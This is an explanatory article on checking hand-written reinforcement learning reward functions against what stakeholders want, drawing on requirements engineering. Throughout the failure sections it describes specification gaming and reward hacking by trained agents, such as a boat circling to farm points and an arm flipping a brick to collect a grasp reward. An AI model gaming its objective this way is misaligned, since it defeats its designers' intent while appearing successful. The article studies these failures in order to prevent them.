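# Validating hand-written reward functions against stakeholder intent before training

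## What does it mean to validate a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal. The code that computes this signal is the reward function. Engineers usually write it by hand, though language models now draft some of it for people to check. The people who commission an agent tell it what to do mainly through this code, so a mistake in the code tends to become a mistake in the agent's behaviour. People often discover such mistakes only after a long training run.

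Validating a reward function means checking, ideally before training, that an agent that maximised it would do what the stakeholders want. Software engineers have faced a similar problem since the 1970s. Requirements engineering, as they call it, means finding out what a system is for, writing that down, and checking that the written version is right.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) defines it by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, a transition function (also called the dynamics) that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1). At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, arrives in a next state s′ and receives the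 reward r(s, a, s′). The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, meaning the average over all the trajectories that chance and the policy might produce.

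A warehouse robot stands four moves from a drop-off point. Each of the first three moves has a reward of −1, for time and battery, and the fourth completes the delivery and has a reward of 10. Staying parked has a reward of 0 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the delivery has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58, which is better than parking. With γ = 0.5, the same delivery has a return of −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 + 1.25 = −0.5, and the best policy is to stay parked. The reward code is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only the code would miss the difference. This is why Muslimani and colleagues always treat the reward function and the discount factor as a pair. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, would also have the reviewer check the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step.

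### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

A reward function is sparse if it is zero almost everywhere, for example 10 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. Sparse rewards are easy to write and understand but hard to learn from, because an untrained robot moving at random may never reach the drop-off point and so never receive a nonzero reward. A dense reward function gives feedback on most steps. This also helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier actions led to a late reward.

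Many designers add reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning but does not measure the desired outcome. Shaping is tempting in driving because much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives, minutes or hours after the decisions that mattered. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that 13 of them used shaping. For instance, agents were rewarded for staying near the centre of the lane or penalised for changing lanes. These are hints about how to drive well, and they can be bad hints in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues point out that the standard textbooks advise designers to measure outcomes and leave the method to the agent.

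Careless shaping can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot adds a bonus of 10 for every move towards the drop-off point and no penalty for moves away from it. At γ = 0.9, the delivery now has a return of about 39.0. A robot that shuttles between two squares forever, one move forward and one move back, has a higher return of about 42.6.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, typically higher for more promising states. The shaped reward is

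r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term cancel in the same way. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, provided the potential is bounded. The new return is therefore the old return minus Φ(s₀). Every trajectory from the same start shifts by the same constant, so their ranking doesn't change.

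In the robot example, let Φ be minus the number of moves left, so that it rises from −4 at the start to 0 at the drop-off point. The delivering robot receives extras of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which come to exactly 4 after discounting. The parked robot receives an extra 0.4 at every step forever, which also comes to 4 after discounting, so it gains no advantage by staying idle. The returns are now 8.58 and 4, and the gap is still 4.58.

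Potential-based shaping comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. They also proved the converse, that any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive constant may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Muslimani and colleagues extended the result from the optimal policy to the ranking of all distributions over trajectories. For runs that never end, shaping preserves this ranking if and only if the distributions share the same distribution of starting states. In a finite run, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, so the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero.

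This matters for validation because two reward functions can differ at every step and still specify the same task. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers write the true reward and the shaping reward as separate functions. Stakeholders then need to judge only the true reward, and the shaping reward needs only a mathematical check.

### Validation and verification

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, 2018), the international standard for requirements engineering, defines requirements validation as confirmation that the requirements define the right system as the stakeholders intend it. A stakeholder is any person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in the system. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished validation from verification with two questions, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am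 I building the right product?" for validation, and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

The word "verification" has two uses that are easy to confuse. In the 29148 standard, requirements verification means checking whether the requirements are well formed. Software can partly automate this. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker with eight rules that catch problems such as vague words, numbers without units and missing acceptance criteria, and notes that it assesses phrasing, not meaning. System verification is the more common use and the one that matters here. *Verification (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, defines it as confirmation that a system fulfils its specified requirements.

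Verifying a reward function includes checking whether the code computes the formula the designer had in mind and whether the trained policy achieves a high return. Validating it means checking whether a high return means that the stakeholders got what they wanted. The shuttling robot above would pass any verification test because its policy is close to optimal for the reward it was given, but it delivers no parcels.

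Validation also depends on whose wishes count, since a reward function might be valid for one group and invalid for another. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, car makers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, and society at large as possible stakeholders in a self-driving car. They expect the weights to differ between regions and even between uses of the same car.

### The relation between specification and requirement

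The most useful account of validation for this purpose comes from "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave has since summed up its message: in the matter of requirements, the environment is "the only thing". University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, condenses the paper's definitions into three kinds of statement:

- A requirement describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine.
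- Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is anyway, with or without the machine.
- A specification also describes something desired, but in a form that engineers can implement directly.

Domain knowledge (K) and the specification (S) must together entail the requirement (R), written K, S ⊢ R. If the world is as the engineers believe and the machine meets the specification, then the customer will get what they want.

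Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, illustrates this with an automatic handbrake. The requirement is that the handbrake releases when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so the specification uses what it can detect: when the variable for the motor reads "up", set the brake control to "off". Suppose that the variable reads "up" exactly when the motor speeds up, the motor speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and the driver presses the accelerator exactly when she wants to start. With these assumptions and one about the brake, the specification provably meets the requirement.

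On a hot day, however, the air conditioner starts and the motor speeds up. The brake releases even though the driver does not want to move. The software meets its specification and the proof is valid, but one of the premises is false. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a serious incident with an Airbus A320 on a wet runway in Warsaw may have had a similar cause. The braking logic relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane skids on a film of water. To find such cases in advance, analysts can look for circumstances that would make each assumption false.

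### The reward function as a specification

Reward design fits this scheme quite well. The specification is the reward function, along with the discount factor and the conditions that end a run. The requirement concerns the resulting behaviour and its effects on the world. The domain knowledge covers the dynamics of the environment and the optimiser, meaning what the learning algorithm will find with this reward and this much computing power. A reward function is valid if the specification and domain knowledge together imply behaviour that the stakeholders want.

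On this view, many reward errors are false beliefs about the world. For example, the penalty for changing lanes promotes safe driving only if keeping to the lane is the safe choice. That assumption is usually true but sometimes badly false, like the one about the aircraft's wheels. Proofreading the code would not reveal the problem, because the assumption is not written in the code.

A reviewer therefore needs to know the domain. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a literature survey, finds that requirements validation depends heavily on such knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the knowledge is usually divided between people. Muslimani and colleagues describe reward design as a collaboration between a domain expert, who knows the task but typically lacks expertise in reinforcement learning, and a practitioner, who writes the reward. The expert can question the assumptions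 about roads and pedestrians, and the practitioner can question those about the optimiser, but neither is well placed to check the whole argument alone.

The analogy is imperfect because an ordinary specification is either met or not met, while a reward function has no such threshold. Every policy has some expected return, and training pushes it upwards until the designer stops. Expected return is also an average over random outcomes, so the requirement has to take a form such as "the car arrives safely in at least this share of drives". Van Lamsweerde says that arguments from specification to requirement become much more complicated for probabilistic requirements and that engineers have little support for handling them.

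Reward functions and specifications also differ in who fills the gaps. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, holds that a specification should give the programmer enough information to build the machine without further knowledge of the environment. A reward function gives far less information. It scores behaviour and leaves the optimiser to find it, so the same reward can produce different agents in different simulators. A programmer who finds a gap in a specification may also ask the client or use common sense, which an optimiser lacks. If a gap in the reward function allows a higher return, training will tend to move the policy towards it. Knox and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Amodei and others, warn that strongly optimising something merely correlated with good performance can make performance worse.

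In the handbrake case, the domain knowledge changes only when the world does, but in reinforcement learning a better algorithm or a larger computing budget also changes it. A reward function that produced good behaviour with a weak optimiser may produce bad behaviour with a strong one, so any validation holds only for a stated range of environments and optimisers.

### Two definitions of a valid reward

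The scheme leaves open what exactly a reward function must get right. The literature contains two answers.

Under the optimal-policy definition, a reward function is valid if the policy that maximises expected return is acceptable to the stakeholders. If several policies tie for the maximum, all of them must be acceptable. Otherwise, a reward function that is zero everywhere would count as valid, because every policy is optimal for it, including the acceptable ones.

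Under the ranking definition, a reward function is valid if ranking trajectories by their return gives the same order as the stakeholder's preferences.

A driving example from Muslimani and colleagues shows how the two differ. A car can complete its drive safely, stay parked, or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. Most people would rank the outcomes in that order. Suppose a designer who worries about cars that never move swaps the last two returns, so that parking gets −50 and crashing gets 0. Safe driving still has the highest return, so the reward is valid on the optimal-policy definition, and if training reached the optimum, nobody would notice a problem. But an agent that has not yet learned to drive safely would get a higher return by crashing than by staying parked. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues regard the optimal-policy definition as too limited, particularly when an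 agent learns while in use and its performance during learning matters.

Agreement on a list of trajectories has its own weakness, because the optimal policy may do something not on the list. If part of the reward is for distance covered, a car that circles a roundabout all day might have a return of 30, even though the reward function still ranks the original three outcomes perfectly.

A reward function must also rank uncertain outcomes as stakeholders would. A policy that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above the parked car. Most stakeholders would put it far below. To rank it below the parked car, the designer would have to set the return of a crash below −90. Crash returns of −50 and −500 produce the same ranking of the three basic outcomes, but only −500 puts this policy below the parked car. Muslimani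 and colleagues therefore apply the ranking definition to probability distributions over trajectories as well as to single trajectories.

In its full form, the ranking definition is the more demanding of the two. If a reward function ranks every distribution that some policy could produce as the stakeholder would, then its optimal policy is the best available by the stakeholder's judgement. No one can compare all of these distributions, and the stakeholder may not have consistent preferences, so a designer can only test agreement on a sample. Neither agreement on a sample nor an acceptable optimal policy guarantees the other. The ranking definition is easier to test, though, because the test needs only some trajectories, a person's judgements and the reward code, while finding the optimal policy generally requires training the agent.

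### Training, watching and adjusting

Most designers write a reward function, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, then change the reward and start again. Knox and colleagues found no formal documentation of how people do this, and in their experience the process varies a good deal between designers.

Repeatedly revising a reward function and retraining the agent can be slow. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a production-level agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days to train on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ten successive revisions would take more than three months. Muslimani and colleagues add that repeated adjustment can fit the reward function to one algorithm or one configuration of the environment, so that it fails with another.

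The method tests the reward function, the dynamics and the optimiser together, so it can expose behaviour that nobody had imagined. Testing them together also makes the results hard to interpret. If the trained car stays parked, the reward function may be wrong, or the optimiser may have failed to find the safe drive that has a higher return. If the car drives well, the reward function may be valid, or the optimiser may have been too weak to find a loophole, meaning behaviour with a high return that the stakeholders would reject.

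When a trained agent behaves badly, the designer can compare the return of its trajectory with that of one the stakeholders like, such as a recording of a human driver. If the bad trajectory has the higher return, the reward function is at fault. If the good trajectory has the higher return and the agent was capable of it, the training is probably at fault. The comparison takes seconds and requires no training, so the designer could have made it at the start if someone had thought of the bad trajectory.

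## How have hand-written rewards failed in games and robotics?

Researchers have published many cases in which an agent earned a high return by doing something its designers did not want. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report collecting around 60 such cases. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

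Surprising behaviour can be desirable. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second Go game against Lee Sedol surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves on the same spectrum as the failures and know of no objective way to tell them apart. Whether a behaviour counts as a failure depends on whether the stakeholders accept the result, so the designers' intent matters as well as the reward they wrote.

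Most well-documented failures involve one of five faults: a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly, a proxy that stops tracking the intended outcome, a missing requirement, a wrong weight, or an error in the simulator. Some cases involve more than one.

### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent learned to balance with only a penalty for falling over, as Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article about the project. The agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

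Riding to the goal was harder, so the designers added shaping. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest. Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledged that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour, in a passage quoted in a presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They do not seem to have needed a special test to notice it. The Danish article includes plots of the bicycle's route from above, where circles of that size would be obvious.

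The warehouse robot that shuttled between two squares exploited the same fault. Potential-based shaping would have removed the fault by taking reward away when the agent rode away from the goal.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* attributes some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. In one example, a soccer-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. The anecdote is second-hand and comes without the reward code or any figures, but the mechanism is the same as in the bicycle example. The robot could keep earning reward for a step towards good play without ever going further.

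The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's own score as the reward. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

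On average, this agent scored 20% more than human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms, and the score alone would have looked excellent. The fault became visible in how the trained agent played. The training was not to blame, because the loop earned more points than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. In OpenAI's account, however, the researchers adopted a score that the game's makers had written for human players, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and added no shaping of their own. Because the targets were the whole reward, fixing it would have required someone to write a reward for finishing the race. If the researchers had added the targets to an existing reward for finishing, they could have removed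 them or replaced them with a potential.

### Proxies that come apart from the outcome

CoastRunners is also an example of a failed proxy, since the score stood in for progress in the race. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) give a cleaner example from robotics in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated robot arm with six joints and three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

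A sparse reward of 1 for stacked bricks did not work, because random movements almost never led to a grasp followed by a stack. The designers therefore added rewards for the stages on the way:

- 0.125 when the fingers are close to the first brick
- 0.25 when the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table
- 1 when the bricks are stacked
- two smoothly varying rewards, one for bringing the fingers closer to the first brick and one for carrying that brick closer to the second

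Popov and colleagues encountered several unexpected failures while designing this published reward function. They describe three in a single sentence and show examples in a video. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by flipping the brick without grasping it.

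The published table of rewards includes a remark that the first brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. In Zave and Jackson's terms, this is domain knowledge that connects the specification (a height) to the requirement (a grasp). Designers rarely write such assumptions next to the reward. But the assumption depends on what is measured, because one point on the brick can be high without the whole brick being high. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to miss one of the conditions that a fuller description of the outcome would need: the bottom face is high, the top face is above the bottom face, and the bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick.

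### Missing requirements

In another, simpler Lego failure, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The designers wanted a grip that would let the arm place the brick on top of the other one, but these rewards depended only on whether the arm had reached and lifted the brick, so any grip that lifted it scored equally well.

A missing requirement is harder to fix when people cannot state it precisely. Racing etiquette is like this. GT Sophy is an agent built by Sony AI that outraced top human players of Gran Turismo, and its designers wanted it to be a good sport as well as fast. Ma and colleagues list the eight terms of the reward function behind their baseline version. Progress along the track earns a reward, and so does overtaking, with a matching penalty for losing a position. The other six terms are all penalties:

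- for time off the course
- for hitting a wall
- for any collision with another car
- for a collision that is the agent's fault
- for large changes in steering angle
- for frequent changes of steering direction

The penalty for at-fault collisions shows how much detail a phrase like "good sportsmanship" can require. The code estimates who caused the collision, and if the agent did, the penalty grows with the square of the difference in velocity between the cars. An impact at a difference of 10 metres per second incurs a penalty 25 times as large as one at 2 metres per second. A simple contact penalty would punish the agent equally for ramming another car and for being rammed. GT Sophy's reward also has a term for all contact, so an at-fault collision is penalised twice. Knox and colleagues regard such overlap as a warning sign, but not as proof of an error.

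Reinforcement learning experts and game designers developed this reward function together over time. Expert human judges typically assess the sportsmanship of production-level agents. Ma and colleagues do not say which incident led to which term, so this is better evidence that the reward function was repaired than of how it failed. People also do not entirely agree on how the agents should race. When ten people familiar with the game compared pairs of agents for racing success, rule-following and sportsmanship, they agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. Some of the pairs they disagreed on may have no correct answer for a reward function to reproduce.

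### Wrong weights

A reward function can contain every term it needs and still fail because one term is too large or too small. Ma and colleagues gave a language model the goal "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" and had it write reward functions for Gran Turismo 7 as weighted sums. In each of four rounds, the system generated ten reward functions and trained agents on up to five of them. A vision-language model chose the best agent, and feedback on that agent guided the next round. The feedback came from a person in one version of the experiment and from a language model in another.

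A final agent counted as valid only if it stayed within limits on time spent touching other cars and time spent off the track. The researchers trained five GT Sophy agents and set each limit at the highest value among them. All ten runs with human feedback produced a valid agent, compared with only three without it. The gap is large, though the sample is small and the feedback came from one of the researchers.

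The researchers also had to adjust their evaluation. Earlier work on racing agents had measured sportsmanship by collision time, so an agent that cut corners without touching anybody would have passed. Ma and colleagues added time off the track after they saw some agents gain an unfair advantage by taking illegal shortcuts.

The language model probably did not leave out the rules of the track. Ma and colleagues examined the 200 reward functions from the runs with human feedback, and every one penalized leaving the track and included a term to discourage collisions. They did not publish the same breakdown for the runs without human feedback. If those reward functions were similar, the fault was most likely in the weights or in how the code calculated the penalties.

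Suppose a car earns 1 for each metre of progress and loses 10 for each second off the track. A shortcut that takes two seconds and saves 100 metres then earns 100 and loses 20. The penalty would have to exceed 50 per second to make this shortcut unprofitable, and a longer shortcut might need a larger one. But a very large penalty may keep the car so far from the edge of the track that it loses races. The right weight therefore depends on the track, and these experiments used only one track and one car.

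Another experiment also suggests that weights matter a lot. Ma and colleagues took the final reward functions from two poorly performing runs and adjusted only the weights on their terms, so that the totals closely followed those of their best reward function. They then trained new agents. One performed better, and the other also finished in higher positions but collided more often.

The remaining Lego failure also came from the balance between reward terms. The arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. Suppose, using the published values and ignoring discounting, that the arm lifts the brick at step 30. If it holds the brick for the remaining 120 steps, it earns 120 × 0.25 = 30. If it starts to place the brick at step 50, earns nothing for five steps and then succeeds, it earns 100 in total, with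 20 × 0.25 = 5 for holding the brick and 95 for having stacked it. If the attempt fails and the arm never recovers the brick, it earns only 5.

The best policy in this example is still to stack. But attempting to stack yields more reward on average than holding the brick only if 5 + 95p > 30, where p is the chance of success, so the arm must succeed in more than about 26% of its attempts. An arm that is still learning will succeed less often than that, so it does better by holding the brick. A reward function with this fault would still count as valid under the optimal-policy definition. The extra reward for carrying the brick towards the stacking site helps the arm progress from holding the brick to stacking it. Of the four reward functions that Popov and colleagues compared, only the one with smoothly varying terms produced a policy that solved the full task from the ordinary starting position.

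They also trained the arm without shaping by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful run by a controller that could already do the task. The arm learned to stack with only the sparse reward, in about a million steps. This method avoids all three Lego failures, since each came from an intermediate reward, but it requires a trained controller or a human demonstrator.

### Simulator errors

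A reward function that is reasonable for the real world may also fail because the simulated world is different. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, as a 2019 video by Code Bullet shows. The designer presumably assumed that the simulated physics would lead the robot to walk.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that this kind of bug could also affect real machines, because the underlying problem is a false assumption that the agent can exploit, and there are plenty of those in the real world. Their hypothetical example is a system that optimises traffic, whose designers assume, perhaps without ever having considered the question, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. The skidding aircraft in the previous section also involved a false assumption, but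 here an optimiser searches for the circumstances in which the assumption fails.

Some simulator inaccuracies don't create loopholes. Randløv's simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, unlike a real one, because this made the equations easier to derive. It also made balancing harder, so it gave the agent nothing to exploit. Popov and colleagues compared their simulation with a real arm in early experiments and found that performance and learning speed generally corresponded well. This is reassuring about ordinary behaviour, but such a comparison might miss an odd movement that works only in the simulator.

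### Which failures get published

These cases are a biased sample. In *The perils of trial-and-error reward design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) describe how experts typically write dense reward functions by ad hoc trial and error. Most of the versions rejected along the way are small failures that the designer has little reason to write up. Popov and colleagues mention "several unexpected failure cases" and describe three, in a paper about learning from less data. Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle was an early setback in a project that later succeeded.

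Mild failures sometimes appear outside the research literature. *Problem and Setup*, an undated log of a hobby project, describes a robot that steered using images from a single camera. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could do forever given enough space. The builder accepted that this was correct under the problem statement and added a small penalty that kept increasing unless the robot drove straight. Many similar failures have probably gone unrecorded.

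Krakovna and colleagues assembled their collection from existing lists and contributions by the AI community, so it includes only cases that somebody noticed and thought worth passing on. People would readily report a burning boat that goes round in circles, but probably not a robot arm that grips parts slightly too hard, even though the arm might cost its owner more. Repeated loops and flipped bricks are also easy to recognise in a few seconds of video, whereas a wrong weight may just make an agent somewhat worse than it should be. Wrong weights are therefore probably more common than the published cases suggest, and some failures must have gone unnoticed.

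The recorded failures can show that a kind of fault is possible, but not how often it occurs. Counting reward functions that look faulty would not show this either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simple shaping that does not guarantee the best policy stays the same. The form of shaping that sent the bicycle in circles is therefore also common in successful projects, and published reward functions for driving have similar flaws.

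Instead of collecting anecdotes, researchers can build the faults deliberately. *Reward hacking* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2025) provides a dataset of four environments with misspecified rewards: traffic control, COVID response, blood glucose monitoring and the Atari game Riverraid. Because the faults are known in advance, a researcher can count how many a given check detects. That count would not measure how often designers make such mistakes in ordinary work.

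| Case | Reward as written | What the designers wanted | What the agent did | How people noticed | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle (Randløv and Alstrøm) | Reward for riding towards the goal, no penalty for riding away | Ride to the goal | Circled the starting point | Behaviour in the first experiments | Repeatable reward |
| Soccer robot (*Policy invariance under reward transformations*) | Reward for touching the ball | Possession, as part of good play | Stayed beside the ball and kept touching it | Second-hand report, no details | Repeatable reward |
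| CoastRunners (OpenAI) | The game's score, earned by hitting targets | Finish the race quickly, ahead of others | Circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets | Behaviour of the trained agent, despite a high score | Repeatable reward, proxy |
| Lego arm, flipped brick (Popov and colleagues) | Grasping reward based on the wrong point on the brick | Pick up the brick | Flipped the brick over | During reward design | Proxy |
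| Lego arm, poor grip (Popov and colleagues) | Rewards for reaching and grasping | A grip that allows stacking | Used a grip unsuitable for stacking | During reward design | Missing requirement |
| Lego arm, no stacking (Popov and colleagues) | Grasping reward that stops before the stacking reward starts | Stack the bricks | Did not stack them | During reward design | Wrong weight |
| Gran Turismo 7 without human feedback (Ma and colleagues) | Weighted sum of terms written by a language model | Win within the rules, with good sportsmanship | Broke the limits on collisions or time off the track in 7 of 10 runs | Measured limits, one of them added after researchers saw illegal shortcuts | Probably wrong weight |
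| Walking robot (Krakovna and colleagues) | Reward intended to produce walking, formula not given | Walk | Hooked its legs together and slid | Visible in a video | Simulator error |

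## Can designers and stakeholders judge a reward function by reading it?

A reader who asked whether the bicycle agent could earn the same reward twice might have predicted, before anyone trained it, that it would ride in circles. Reading a reward function also takes little effort. Software engineers have measured how many defects people find by reading requirements and designs, but there is less evidence on reward functions, and most of it concerns the people who write them rather than those who review them.

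### What reviewers find in ordinary software

In an inspection, several people read a document to find its defects before anyone builds on it. In the formal version, the Fagan inspection, the readers have defined roles, prepare alone and then meet. A walkthrough is less demanding because nobody has to prepare and a moderator leads the group through the document. Many engineers use "review" and "inspection" interchangeably.

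Median estimates of the share of defects that reviews catch differ by a factor of two. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, reports a median of 30%, with a range of 8.5% to 92.7%. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, give a median of about 60%, with a range of 31% to 93%. They say the rate depends on the number and type of reviews, the size and complexity of the system, and how many of its defects are easier to find by running it. Reviews that miss many defects can still be worthwhile because early repairs take less work. By Wagner's averages, a defect takes about one hour of work to remove after a requirements review and about 27 hours once the software is in use.

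The method of reading seems to matter. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, had teams of three inspect the specifications of a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. Some teams had only a list of fault types, and some had a checklist of questions. In the rest, each member followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. These procedures raised the detection rate from 21% to 38% among 18 professional developers, and from 35% to 51% among 48 graduate students. Checklists were no better than unguided reading. Team meetings added nothing overall. The professionals first noticed 5.0% of the faults at a meeting, but failed to report 6.7% that a member had already found alone.

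An independent replication reproduced the finding about meetings but found no advantage for the procedures. Other experiments favour guided reading. *Using Inspection Technology* (2000) reports that teams found 58% of defects in design documents when each reader took a different perspective, and 43% with checklists. Giving each reader a specific job is therefore reasonable, though it may not help them find more defects.

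Reviewers also need to know what the stakeholders agreed on. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software designs and had AI models review them. Some reviewers had only the design document, while others also had the conversation in which a developer had settled the design.

| Type of defect | Found with the document alone | Found with the conversation too |
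|---|---|---|
| Visible in the document, such as a contradiction | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| An agreed decision left out | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| A conflict with an agreement recorded only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |

The 0.2% partly reflects Farrag's decision to discard conflicts that test readers could spot from the document alone, but the underlying problem is real. In one design, pending commands expired after five minutes, although the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The sentence specifying five minutes was clear, and nothing else in the document contradicted it. A weight in a reward function can be wrong in the same way, and a reviewer who sees only the code cannot detect the error.

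### Thirty experts and four numbers

Reward functions are often much shorter than software specifications, so they should be easier to check. Booth and colleagues studied an extreme case, a reward function consisting of just four numbers.

They first surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design one. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and more than half were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents along the way. Participants could earn a bonus for the best results.

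The task was a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another and some walls between. At each of 200 steps the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry. The participants had to assign a reward to each of four conditions:

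- hungry and thirsty
- hungry but not thirsty
- fed but thirsty
- fed and not thirsty

The task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], is a valid reward function. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues tested each submission by computing its best policy and checking whether that policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the task metric did. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submissions passed, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. The rest failed to encode the task, even though the participants could train agents and watch the results.

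### Why drinking forever was optimal

Participant P25 reasoned roughly that being fed and not thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being hungry and thirsty is worst, so it gets −1. Of the two states in between, P25 considered being hungry but not thirsty better than being thirsty but not hungry. The resulting reward values were [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids in the study. Thirst arrives after ten steps of eating on average, so a typical trip goes like this:

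| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat without becoming thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eat once more and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | | **2.65** |
| **Drink for 29 steps instead** | **29** | **0.3** | **8.7** |

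The walk back cancels everything the agent gained by eating. This calculation overstates the benefit of eating, because it assumes that the agent reaches the food before it becomes thirsty, which happens on only 39% of such trips (0.9⁹). The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat, even with a discount factor of 0.99.

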